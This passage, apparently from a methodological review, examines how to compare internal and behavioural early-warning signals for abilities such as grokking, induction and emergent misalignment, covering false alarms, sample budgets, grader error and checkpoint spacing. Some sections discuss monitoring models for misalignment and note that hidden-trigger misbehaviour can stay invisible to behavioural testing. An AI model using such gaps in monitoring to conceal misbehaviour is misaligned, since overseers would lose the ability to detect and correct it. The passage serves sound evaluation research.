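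Wang and colleagues also tried to compare their behavioural signal on equal terms with an internal one, the total size of the weights. They set each threshold so that the alarm fired in half of the negative runs in one batch, then applied both thresholds to a second batch. In the second batch, the weight-size alarm never fired, while the behavioural alarm caught three quarters of the grokking runs with a median lead of only about 270 steps.

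This result does not clearly favour the behavioural signal. In a pool of 22 runs, the highest weight size in each run separated grokking from non-grokking runs with a score of 0.98, while the highest value of the behavioural signal scored only 0.41. The thresholds were matched in the first batch but probably no longer matched in the second, so Wang and colleagues say a fair comparison would require resetting the threshold for each signal. A researcher who matches false alarm rates on one set of runs therefore needs to check that they still match on the runs used to measure lead time.

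### Studying only the runs that changed

Ecologists faced the same problem when they looked for signs that a lake, a fishery or a coral reef was about to collapse. Typical signs are rising variance and rising autocorrelation (each measurement increasingly resembles the one before it). In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) pointed out that researchers had mostly tested these signs on systems already known to be approaching a transition, and had therefore largely overlooked false alarms. They proposed plotting the share of transitions an indicator detects against its false alarm rate, and found that common indicators could have severe error rates even under favourable assumptions.

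Selecting systems by their outcome can also create the warning signs. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), by the same two ecologists, simulated populations that could collapse only by chance. It then examined only those that had collapsed, as a researcher working from historical records would. Variance and autocorrelation tended to rise before the collapse, even though nothing had been pushing these populations towards it. A population has to wander away from its usual level before it can collapse by chance, and this wandering can look like a trend. A study of grokking could have the same bias if it keeps only the training runs that grok.

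The paper's title refers to a mistake about evidence in court. A prosecutor argues that an innocent person would rarely match the evidence, so a person who matches is rarely innocent. The equivalent mistake in training is to confuse how often an alarm precedes a change with how often a change follows an alarm. If h is the share of changes that the alarm catches, f is its false alarm rate and b is the share of all runs in which the change happens, then

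probability of a change after an alarm = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)].

If only 2% of runs change, an alarm that catches 90% of changes and fires in 10% of negative runs is usually wrong when it fires. The probability of a change after an alarm is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.098), or about 16%. A study of positive runs alone can estimate the hit rate h, but not the false alarm rate f or the base rate b.

In Wang and colleagues' test, 5 of the 17 runs grokked (29%). Their chosen alarm fired in 10 runs, and 4 of those grokked (40%). The looser rule caught all 5 grokking runs but fired in 16 runs, so its alarm raised the probability of grokking only from 29% to 31%.

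In ecology, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tests whether temperature signals can distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapse from colonies that survive, and concludes that critical slowing down in these signals does not give actionable warning.

Aligning runs by the time of a change can also select them by outcome. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) tracks a measure called D, which averages 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 afterwards. In networks learning addition modulo 59, D stayed above 1 in runs that failed to grok, and the two groups separated 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. The paper proposes D as an early-warning diagnostic because of this separation. But the crossing at 1 is clear only when the runs are aligned by the epoch at which each one grokked. In ordinary training time,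 the averaged curve shows no evident crossing, because some runs grok ten times later than others. Someone watching a run can't align it this way, since its grokking epoch is still unknown and may never come. A test of D as an alarm would apply a fixed rule to each run separately, from the start of training, and count how often it fired in runs that grokked and in runs that didn't.

### Memorisation as a rival alarm

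Even a sound internal measure has to be compared with very simple alarms, such as memorisation. Sivasankar dated memorisation to the point where a network reached 99% accuracy on its training examples, which makes it a behavioural signal. It came before grokking in all 179 of Sivasankar's grokking runs. In all nine tasks, its average lead was longer than that of the proposed internal signal, whichever rule Sivasankar used for the internal signal.

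Memorisation is not a useful predictor of grokking because, within each task, every run memorised at the same checkpoint, for example step 200 for multiplication modulo 97. Its timing therefore does not distinguish fast runs from slow ones, or either from runs that never grok. Yet most internal signals cannot match its perfect record in 179 runs. A positive lead is therefore not enough, and any proposed signal should do something that memorisation cannot. In an earlier version of the paper, Sivasankar presented the internal measure as a causal precursor of grokking and the earliest available predictor of the new mechanism, but later withdrew both claims.

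The same comparison is revealing for a signal with a more impressive theory behind it. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measured how evenly a network's activations vary across different directions. They took the last activations before the output on 512 training examples and found the main directions of variation. If p_k is the share of the variation along direction k and there are d directions, the normalised entropy is

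H = −Σ p_k ln p_k / ln d.

H is 1 when the variation is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies along one direction. In one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 97, H fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 when the networks grokked. Truong and colleagues dated the collapse to the first evaluation at which H had dropped by more than 0.05 over a window of 1,000 steps. The collapse came before test accuracy reached 99% in all ten seeds, by an average of 1,020 steps.

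Training accuracy in these runs was perfect by about step 500, and the average run grokked at step 14,360, so an alarm triggered by memorisation would have led by nearly 13,900 steps. That longer lead doesn't make memorisation the better alarm, so the 1,020-step lead needs support from runs that did not grok.

In the paper's most informative negative run, Truong and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without a transformer's attention mechanism, on arithmetic modulo 41. Its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in any of the ten grokking runs, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. They conclude that the fall in entropy is necessary for grokking in their experiments but not sufficient. This run is a false alarm for the entropy signal, from the only multilayer perceptron they describe.

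There is some evidence on the other side from transformers. In a separate experiment, 2 of 30 runs failed to grok within 50,000 steps, and in both of them H stayed above the threshold. However, Truong and colleagues were deliberately preventing the collapse in this experiment by mixing 10% of another example's activations into each example's own. The two failures therefore do not show how entropy behaves when an undisturbed transformer fails to grok. (The mixing itself delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average. Like Xu's interventions, this is evidence about causes and does not show that entropy gives earlier warning than behaviour.)

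The alarm also missed changes on another task, in which transformers learned to compose permutations of five objects. All ten runs grokked, but the collapse rule fired beforehand in only five. Truong and colleagues blame the 1,000-step window, which is long for runs that grok within 5,400 steps. This explanation is plausible, but a user would still have had no warning in half of the runs.

The paper also states that H falls below a critical threshold of 0.609 before grokking in every run, but its own data contradict this. The threshold is the average value of H at grokking, and in the ten runs these values ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. H was therefore above the threshold at grokking in at least one run. It could have dipped below 0.609 earlier and recovered, but the paper describes a steady decline. H was also above 0.609 at grokking in three of five further runs. The 1,020-step lead is unaffected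 because it comes from the separate rule about a drop of 0.05.

Truong and colleagues go further and use the distance between H and the threshold to forecast the grokking step. They report an average error of 3.2% on runs left out of the fit, but they measure it just before grokking, when always answering "at the next step" would be more accurate. They also report an advance warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the forecast first comes within 20% of the true grokking step. Nobody can tell when that happens until the run is over, and a constant forecast can also come within 20% by luck. In the five further runs, the networks grokked at steps 9,200, 11,300, 12,000, 12,300 and 26,500. Always answering "step 12,000" would be within 20% of the truth from the first step in three of the five.

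### Different kinds of negative run

A false alarm rate depends on which negative runs the researcher chooses. The closest match to a positive run is a failed run with the same settings. Such failures can be rare, as in Sivasankar's experiments, where only 1 of 180 runs never grokked. A run that appears to have failed may also just need more time. On one task, combining the rotations and reflections of a 16-sided polygon, 14 of Sivasankar's 20 networks grokked within 12,000 steps, and 19 did when the limit was raised to 20,000. Five of the six apparent negatives were therefore slow positives, and an early alarm in any of them would have been correct.

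Researchers can produce failures more reliably by altering a setting, as in Xu's controls, which had no weight decay. But the alarm may then respond to the setting and not to the approaching change. Wang and colleagues' runs used five levels of weight decay, which directly affects the size of the weights. This may partly explain why weight size separated their grokking and non-grokking runs so well. Using a different architecture, such as the perceptron in the entropy study, introduces even more differences.

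Howe took more care than anyone else in this literature over control runs, in which the network cannot acquire the ability however long it trains. These runs keep training as similar as possible to a normal run but remove the one thing that the ability requires. For induction, this means either removing from the training data the pattern that would reward the ability, or blocking the part of the architecture that would carry it out.

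A negative run can be made deliberately difficult by also giving the network some other reason to develop the internal signal. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies similar cases in ecology, where some classes of systems always show the standard warning signs although they have no critical transition. Easy negative runs would never expose this kind of false alarm, so a researcher has to ask what else could make the signal rise, and then build a run in which that happens.

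Across Howe's 466 grokking runs, no alarm rule gave useful forecasts while keeping false alarms to 5%, because the difficult negative runs produced stronger signals than the runs that grokked. Thresholds fitted on one kind of task also did not transfer to another. In one case Howe had a single negative run, so the measured false alarm rate could only be 0 or 100% and barely restricted the fitted rule. Howe then required a minimum number of negative runs.

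One of the failed signals was an internal measure that a researcher can calculate without knowing the correct answers. Such a measure would be valuable for abilities that nobody knows how to test. It looked promising at first, but a confirmation test showed that it was detecting Howe's intervention on the training runs, not the approach of grokking. Manufactured negatives always carry this risk because the researcher has to intervene in the run to produce them.

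### A precursor of induction against the training loss

Howe had more success with induction in small language models. The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, plus 15 blocked runs. The internal precursor, attention to the previous token, ranked the 30 runs no better than the training loss did. But its median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of training, compared with 50 steps for the loss.

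Howe originally planned to score the signals by rank correlation alone, but recorded this as a failed prediction because alarms that go off only as the event happens can still score well. Howe now reports the correlation and the lead time together.

The gap between the internal signal's 975-step lead and the loss rule's 50-step lead depends on how Howe set the loss threshold as well as on the internal signal. Howe describes the loss rule as a best case, which appears to mean that the threshold was chosen to rank runs best, since ranking was the original score. That threshold is likely to lie on the steep part of the loss curve, close to the event. Because the loss is falling, a higher threshold would have fired no later, giving a lead of at least 50 steps and probably more.

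The 50-step figure comes from a loss threshold that seems to have had a different purpose, so it does not measure the longest warning that behaviour could have given. How much more warning a looser threshold could give depends on false alarms. The loss also falls in blocked runs, because the network still learns everything except induction. If a threshold loose enough to lead by several hundred steps also fired in those runs, the loss would be a poor alarm and the internal signal's reputation would be justified. If it did not, much of the internal signal's 925-step advantage would disappear. The precursor should therefore be compared with the loosest loss threshold that fires in none of the 15 blocked runs.

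In the artificial language where attending to the previous token is useful even without induction, the precursor formed in all ten blocked runs, so it failed as an alarm. Designing this language took several attempts, because nothing in training favoured the precursor if the language was impossible to learn, and the network did not acquire induction within the training budget if the language was too rich. These false alarms could not have been predicted from the precursor's long lead in the original language.

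Howe's repair also requires an early behavioural sign of induction, because either signal alone gives false alarms under some conditions. The combined rule gave none in either language, and in the difficult language it ranked the runs perfectly by the timing of induction.

With this repair, the rule needs both signs, so it cannot fire before the behavioural sign appears and gives no more lead than watching that sign alone at the same threshold. The internal signal instead makes the alarm more reliable by ruling out cases in which the behavioural sign is misleading. This could still give a longer lead at equal false alarm rates, because a purely behavioural rule might need a higher threshold, and so fire later, to avoid the same mistakes. Comparing the two curves of lead against false alarm rate would again show whether it does.

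### The blind tests

Howe also tested whether the alarm could forecast when induction would appear. The first version of the forecast added a fixed delay of about 975 steps to the step at which the alarm fired, with an interval based on how much the delay had varied in earlier runs. The interval contained the true step in all 15 runs held back for testing. The test was not strictly blind, since Howe had already seen data from the experiment.

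Howe then froze the rule and posted it in a public code repository before training networks with two new configurations. The intervals contained the true step in 10 of 10 runs with the first configuration and 9 of 10 with the second. This is much stronger evidence than most of the literature offers, because Howe could not adjust the thresholds after seeing the results.

The fixed delay worked in the two blind tests only because their new configurations happened to leave the overall speed of learning about the same. When Howe halved the learning rate, the gap between alarm and event became 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size (the number of examples per training step) made it 2.35 times as long.

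Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the ratio of the alarm step to the event step was more stable than the gap between them. The alarm typically came 84% of the way to the event (range 74% to 90%). The new forecast multiplied the alarm step by 1.11 for the earliest plausible date and by 1.36 for the latest. For an alarm at step 5,000, the forecast range for induction is steps 5,550 to 6,800. Howe froze this rule as well and tested it at another new learning rate. All five events fell inside their intervals, and there were no false alarms in new negative runs.

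The interval is wide, covering nearly the whole range of the earlier 80 runs, but the five new ratios lay close together, between 1.16 and 1.23. The tests therefore support the claim that an alarm of this kind can forecast induction in small transformers under moderate changes of settings. They do not show that the forecast needs an internal signal, because a behavioural alarm that also came at a steady fraction of the way to the event could give equally good intervals.

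### What zero false alarms can establish

Howe's combined rule produced no false alarms in 33 manufactured negative runs. This is an unusually large number for this literature, but the true false alarm rate could still be well above zero. If an alarm has a false alarm rate f, the probability that it stays silent in n independent negative runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

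upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Negative runs without a false alarm | 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 33 | 9% |
| 59 | 5% |

A rule that raises no alarms in ten difficult runs could still fire in a quarter of such runs. Establishing a rate below 5% takes 59 runs without an alarm, so 33 are not enough. Establishing a rate below 1% takes 299.

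The bound also assumes that future negatives resemble the ones in the test. Howe's 33 runs come from two kinds of artificial language, and pooling them can hide a serious weakness. A rule that never fired in the 23 easy runs but fired in all ten difficult ones would have a pooled rate of 30%, which describes neither kind. Reporting the two groups separately would show the difference, but with no false alarms, the bound for the ten difficult runs is 26%, compared with 9% for all 33.

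The developers of the largest models face a harder version of this problem. As Howe notes, they usually have a single training run and no blocked version to compare it with. They also don't know the internal precursors of most of the abilities that worry them. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs, which is feasible in principle at any scale. Developers could produce many of these runs with little compute by using small models, but a false alarm rate measured on small models would apply to a large model only if the alarm behaves similarly in both.

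## Sample budgets and statistical power

Even when two signals have matched false alarm rates, the one the researcher measures more precisely has an advantage. Suppose the rate of dangerous answers and the strength of an internal feature start to rise at the same training step. A researcher who grades 20 answers at each checkpoint will probably see nothing dangerous until the rate reaches several per cent. If the same researcher averages the internal feature over thousands of prompts, they can detect a much smaller rise. They will then record an earlier onset for the internal feature, although both changes began at the same step.

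### What a score of zero rules out

In the imaginary run, let s(t) now be the rate of a behaviour, meaning the probability that one sampled answer shows it. The bound for an alarm that stays silent in n negative runs, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), applies equally to n independent answers that contain no example of the behaviour. For large n, it is close to −ln 0.05 / n, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so

upper 95% limit on the rate ≈ 3/n.

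This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations cannot rule out a death rate of 3%, and the same limit applies to a researcher who finds no misaligned answers among 100. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the activation of an internal feature rose in models that still scored 0% for misalignment. That score is also compatible with a range of low misalignment rates.

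The same equation gives the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a real change. A rate of 3/n gives a 95% chance of at least one hit, so the behaviour becomes detectable when s(t) reaches 3/n.

| Samples at the checkpoint | Rate detected with 95% probability | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4,131 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,548 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 2,972 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 2,396 |

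Each tenfold increase in samples makes detection about 250 × ln 10 = 576 steps earlier, because s(t) takes that long to grow tenfold while it is small. Two researchers studying the same run, one with 100 samples per checkpoint and the other with 10,000, would place the behavioural onset more than 1,100 steps apart.

Each figure covers a single checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints can also produce a hit, so the first hit in a run often comes sooner than one would expect from the table.

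### Averages of internal readings

An internal signal is often an average of readings over prompts. Let the full effect δ be how far this average moves when the ability goes from 0 to 1, measured in standard deviations of the readings across prompts. At ability s, the average has moved by sδ, and its standard error over n prompts is 1/√n in the same units.

To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the researcher sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors above the baseline. For the signal to cross this threshold with 95% probability, its true value must lie another 1.645 standard errors higher. The two margins add up to 3.29, so detection happens near

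s = 3.29/(δ√n).

| Signal | Detection with n = 100 (step) | Detection with n = 10,000 (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, no grading errors | 4,131 | 2,972 |
| Internal, δ = 1 | 4,822 | 4,155 |
| Internal, δ = 3 | 4,476 | 3,875 |
| Internal, δ = 10 | 4,155 | 3,572 |
| Internal, δ = 30 | 3,875 | 3,296 |

Because of the square root, ten times as many prompts make internal detection only about 288 steps earlier, half the gain for behavioural detection. Setting the two formulas equal shows that the internal signal comes first only if δ is greater than about 1.1√n, which is 11 for 100 samples and 110 for 10,000. Behavioural detection does well here because a single bad answer is conclusive if the grader never makes mistakes, whereas a small shift in an average could always be noise.

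Unequal sample sizes can reverse this result. With δ = 3, the behavioural signal leads by 345 steps with 100 samples of each and by about 900 steps with 10,000 of each. But a researcher who takes 10,000 internal readings and grades only 100 answers will report that the internal signal led by 256 steps.

The comparison still unfairly favours the internal signal, because its 5% false alarm rate applies to each checkpoint. Over 100 checkpoints with independent noise, it would almost certainly raise at least one false alarm. Keeping the rate at 5% for the whole run requires a rate of about 0.05% per checkpoint, which increases the figure of 3.29 to 4.94 and delays detection by about 100 steps.

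But a careful design can make δ large. If the researcher reuses the same prompts at every checkpoint, as Nghiem and colleagues did, subtracting each prompt's starting value removes permanent differences between prompts. Some of the remaining noise comes from training itself, which also shifts activations for reasons unrelated to the ability.

More prompts cannot average out drift that affects all of them together. If this drift has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error becomes √(1/n + 0.01), which never falls below 0.1. With δ = 3 and 10,000 prompts, the drift delays detection from step 3,875 to about step 4,480, which is no earlier than with 100 prompts and no drift.

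### Grader errors and repeated prompts

Behavioural scores have their own noise, since the grader is usually another language model and makes mistakes. If it catches a share h of the bad answers and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, the share of flagged answers is

f + s(h − f).

With h = 90% and f = 1%, the grader flags on average one of 100 good answers by mistake, so a single flag no longer shows that the behaviour is present. Keeping false alarms below 5% now requires at least four flags. The sample reaches four flags with 95% probability once the behaviour's true rate is about 7.4%, which delays detection from step 4,131 to step 4,368. With 10,000 answers the delay is longer, from step 2,972 to about step 3,620.

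In large samples, the flagged share behaves like the internal averages above, with a full effect of

δ = (h − f)/√(f(1 − f)).

This is 8.9 for the grader in the example, but only 2.7 if the grader wrongly flags 10% of good answers. With that error rate, an internal signal with δ = 10 would beat the behavioural signal at 10,000 samples each, although it loses heavily under a perfect grader. A comparison should therefore report the grader's error rates alongside the sample size.

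Repeated prompts reduce the value of a sample further. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) retrained a model on good and bad financial advice in turn. At every 25th checkpoint, they asked it eight harmless questions 50 times each. A grader scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and they counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

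With no misaligned answers among 400, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.75%, but answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. If each prompt has m answers and any two of them have correlation ρ, then n answers are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.1 would reduce 400 answers to the equivalent of 68 and raise the limit to about 4.4%. In the imaginary run, this would delay detection from step 3,779 to step 4,232. With perfect correlation, only eight independent answers would remain.

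New prompts therefore improve an estimate of an average rate more than repeats do. Repeats are necessary for estimating how likely a model is to succeed at least once in k tries at the same prompt. Singh and Singh (2026) proved in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n samples per problem are generally not enough to determine this probability when k is larger than n, even with an unlimited number of problems.

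Evaluations with few attempts per problem can leave very large uncertainty about failure rates after many more attempts. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to examine what an evaluation with 16 attempts per problem could establish about failure after 1,000 attempts. In four case studies, the highest failure rate compatible with the data ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest.

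Researchers can narrow the range by assuming a shape for the distribution of difficulty. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and divides the sampling budget unevenly across problems. Such forecasts can work well, but they depend on the assumed shape. In one of Singh and Singh's analyses, a beta-based forecast understated the remaining failures on school mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85.

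### Delay and information per observation

A researcher can also accumulate evidence from one checkpoint to the next. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how quickly this can reveal a change. Observations follow one distribution, f₀, until an unknown moment and another, f₁, afterwards. Let γ be the average time between false alarms that the user will accept. Let I be the information per observation, defined as the average of ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) over observations x made after the change. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible average delay in the worst case is approximately

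delay = ln γ / I.

Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain how a rule called CUSUM detects a change. It keeps a running total, adding ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) for each new observation x and resetting to zero whenever the total would become negative. The alarm fires when the total reaches ln γ. Before the change, the added terms are negative on average, so the total stays near zero. After the change, they average I, so the total takes about ln γ / I observations to reach the threshold.

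If a developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 checkpoints, ln γ = 6.9. The detection delay is then about 14 checkpoints if each checkpoint supplies 0.5 units of information, and between three and four if each supplies 2 units. Taking ten times as many independent samples per checkpoint supplies ten times the information and cuts the delay to about a tenth. Accepting ten times as many false alarms, or one per 100 checkpoints, shortens the delay by only about a third. An unequal sample budget can therefore distort the measured lead time much more than a moderate mismatch in false alarm rates.

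The formula is only a guide for training runs, because it assumes an abrupt change and independent observations. Abilities often grow gradually, and successive checkpoints share most of their training history.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to detectors that monitor a language model's answer as it is generated and raise an alarm when the model starts hallucinating. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, and with an estimated 3.5 units of information per token in the available measurements, the shortest possible delay was ln(100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens.

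The fastest detector at this false alarm rate had a delay of 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of the hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the detectors' average delays rose to 56–66 tokens. Much of the gap arose because the fastest detector's score captured only 0.78 of the 3.5 units. Similarly, the information inside a network is only an upper limit on what a particular probe and alarm rule can use.

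### Measuring and forecasting rare behaviours

A behavioural curve may look flat at zero only because the evaluation used too few samples. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which compared models of different sizes. For each question, they sampled answers until r were correct, with r as small as 1 or 2, and estimated the success rate as r/K, where K was the number of samples taken. They capped K at a large number such as 100,000.

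Small models that would ordinarily have scored zero succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with model size. Using models with 30 million to 1.5 billion weights, Hu and colleagues predicted that a model with 2.4 billion would score 5.987% on a programming test, and it scored 5.990%. Other forecasts were less exact. When the task was to name films from emoji, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

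Massive sampling also has limits. On three of eight tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples. The method is also unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because guessing among four options gives the right answer 25% of the time, which hides small improvements.

The estimate r/K is also too high on average when r is small. With r = 1 and a true rate of 0.1%, it averages about 0.69%, because an early success gives a very large estimate. For r of at least 2, the estimate (r − 1)/(K − 1) is unbiased.

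In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found an approach that needs less compute for behaviours that never appear in a small test. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 queries written to get a model to explain how to make the substance. They then calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful answer to each query. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. The result is a behavioural signal because it depends only on output probabilities.

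Jones and colleagues converted each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 queries, then extended it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new queries.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some were far off. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter most because they falsely reassure developers.

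Measuring the probability of one exact sentence misses other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test that sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still accurate, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but the test needed at least a million answers.

Both studies examined finished models, but a researcher could apply either method to successive checkpoints. An internal signal that beats a count of bad answers to 100 queries might not beat the output probabilities for the same queries.

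### What counts as an equal budget

Researchers can equalise several things, and the choice can decide which signal wins.

| Held equal | What the researcher matches | What the comparison ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Number of prompts at each checkpoint | Cost of writing and grading answers |
| Generated tokens | Amount of text the model writes | Cost of reading prompts and of internal measurements |
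| Compute | Calculations by the model, probe and grader, including training the probe | Human work |
| Money | Spending on computing, grading and staff | Differences in prices between developers |
| Labelled data | Examples with known answers, including those used to train the probe and set thresholds | Running costs after set-up |

Suppose a prompt has 50 tokens and an answer has 200, and reading or writing any token takes the same compute. An internal reading uses only the 50 prompt tokens. A graded answer uses 250, plus another 250 for a grader of the same size to read, so a researcher can take ten internal readings with the compute needed for one graded answer.

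With δ = 3 and a perfect grader, the behavioural signal is detectable 345 steps before the internal signal when each gets 100 prompts. At equal compute, the internal signal gets 1,000 readings and is detectable at step 4,168, only 37 steps after the behavioural signal. Equalising generated tokens gives no usable comparison, because reading the internal signal generates none.

Counting the labelled data used to train the probe can shift the result again. If the researcher graded 2,000 answers to train the probe and the run has 50 checkpoints, the behavioural test should receive another 40 answers per checkpoint. This moves its detection from step 4,131 to step 4,045.

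Jones and colleagues faced a similar choice when they compared two models for writing harmful test queries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was between 10 and 100 times as expensive as Claude 3.5 Haiku in their scenarios, so they compared the models at equal compute. In one example, Sonnet did better when both models wrote the same number of queries, but Haiku did better when it wrote ten times as many for the same cost.

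It is debatable whether an internal measurement should get more samples because it is cheap. The argument for allowing them is that a developer has a fixed budget and wants the earliest reliable warning. If an internal reading costs a tenth as much as a graded answer, taking ten times as many is sensible, and requiring equal numbers of prompts would discard the method's main benefit. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues could separate their misaligned models from their aligned ones by how much an internal feature had risen on a single prompt, which no behavioural test could do with one graded answer.

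The argument against counting a lead obtained with extra samples is that it doesn't show that anything inside the network changed first, and it may disappear when grading takes fewer resources. An internal reading that takes little compute can also require a lot of set-up. Before using their single-prompt test, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had trained a separate network to split the model's activations into 2.1 million features, compared nine misaligned models with the original, and tested 1,000 candidate features. Some behavioural measurements, such as output probabilities, also take little compute.

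Both arguments are right, but about different claims. For a claim about order, the researcher should measure both signals with enough samples that adding more would hardly move either onset. For a claim about detection, the internal signal can fairly be credited with needing fewer resources, provided that the comparison includes the resources used for set-up and the behavioural side may also use the most efficient test available. A developer who will monitor many runs can spread the set-up resources across all of them, whereas a developer with one run has to count them all towards that run.

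### When more samples do not help

The rule of three bounds the rate of a behaviour only on the kind of prompt tested. Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of the misalignment that their harmless questions had revealed. Training had led the model to give harmful answers to harmless questions but had left its responses to harmful requests largely unchanged. More samples from StrongREJECT would have measured those responses more precisely, but would not have measured the harmful answers to harmless questions.

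Hidden triggers create the same difficulty. If a model misbehaves only when a certain phrase appears, and no test prompt contains that phrase, the measured rate stays at zero however many samples the researcher draws. Drawing new prompts from real use helps only if the phrase is common enough. If it appears in one prompt in a million, the researcher needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries resemble the test queries, so their forecasts have this limitation too.

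Resampling is also useless when the model always chooses its most likely output, because the same prompt then gives the same answer every time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this case for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. By the rule of three, reliably seeing a one-in-a-billion event takes three billion different inputs.

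They estimated these probabilities from the model's activations instead. Their method starts with a set of typical activations and keeps those closest to producing the rare output. It then copies the survivors, varies the copies slightly and repeats the selection until the output appears. Multiplying the shares that survive each round gives the estimate. If half survive each time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about 1 in a billion.

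In tests on small transformers, methods that searched for suitable input text often found none and returned an estimate of zero. The strongest earlier method based on activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. The new method did better in the one- and four-layer models, and about the same in the two-layer model, when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The earlier method could do better when underestimates carried a much heavier penalty, because it tended to overestimate.

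An internal measurement can estimate the probability of events too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, but it relies on an assumption in place of the missing samples. Parulekar and Liu's method assumes that a fitted description matches the activations real inputs produce, and its estimates can be wrong if the fit is poor. An internal signal measured on ordinary prompts may also miss a behaviour that needs a special trigger, so researchers still have to test the signal on runs where the trigger is known.

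## Checkpoint spacing and the time axis

A change that happens between two checkpoints becomes visible only at the second one, however many samples a researcher takes at each. If a signal is below its threshold at step 4,000 and above it at step 5,000, the recorded onset is step 5,000, but the true onset could be anywhere in between, which statisticians call interval censoring.

Epidemiologists often know events only by their dates, which adds uncertainty to their estimates of delays such as the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises researchers always to adjust for this uncertainty. A lead time is also a delay whose start and end are both uncertain.

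### How spacing blurs a lead

Suppose a researcher checks both signals every D steps and records the internal onset at step i and the behavioural onset at step b. The internal change happened after step i − D and no later than step i, and the behavioural change happened after step b − D and no later than step b. If the observed lead, b − i, is k checkpoints, or kD steps, then

(k − 1)D < true lead < (k + 1)D.

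When checks are 1,000 steps apart and the observed lead is 1,000 steps, the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 2,000 steps. If the observed lead is zero, either signal could have come first by up to 1,000 steps.

Short leads therefore often appear as zero. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and onsets fall at random between them, a true lead of 200 steps appears as zero in 80% of runs and as 1,000 steps in the other 20%. The mean over many runs is still correct at 200 steps, but the median is zero.

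Nghiem and colleagues measured both signals every 10 steps. In the 24 dangerous runs, their monitor fired before the behavioural crossing in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead was zero, which could conceal a real lead of a few steps. The mean lead is more informative here, but it was only 0.4 steps, a net gain of one checkpoint across all 24 runs. They therefore recommend the monitor as a way to decide, with little compute, which checkpoints need a full behavioural test, and do not claim that it gives consistent advance warning.

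With enough runs, a researcher can estimate the distribution of leads from the intervals instead of from the rounded numbers. The usual method assumes that a change is equally likely at any point within its interval. Charniga and colleagues warn that this assumption becomes unreliable when intervals are long, and that dropping cases in which the second event has not happened by the end of the study makes the typical delay look too short. The equivalent case in training is a run that stops after the internal alarm but before the behaviour changes.

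Even without modelling, researchers can report the interval in which an ability appeared. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for a language model's ability to withhold a label when the prompt gives no reason to repeat one. In an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion weights, the ability appeared "between 315B and 839B tokens" of training text. A version with 7 billion weights already had it at the first checkpoint tested, after 42 billion tokens, so the data give only an upper bound on when it appeared.

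### Unequal logging

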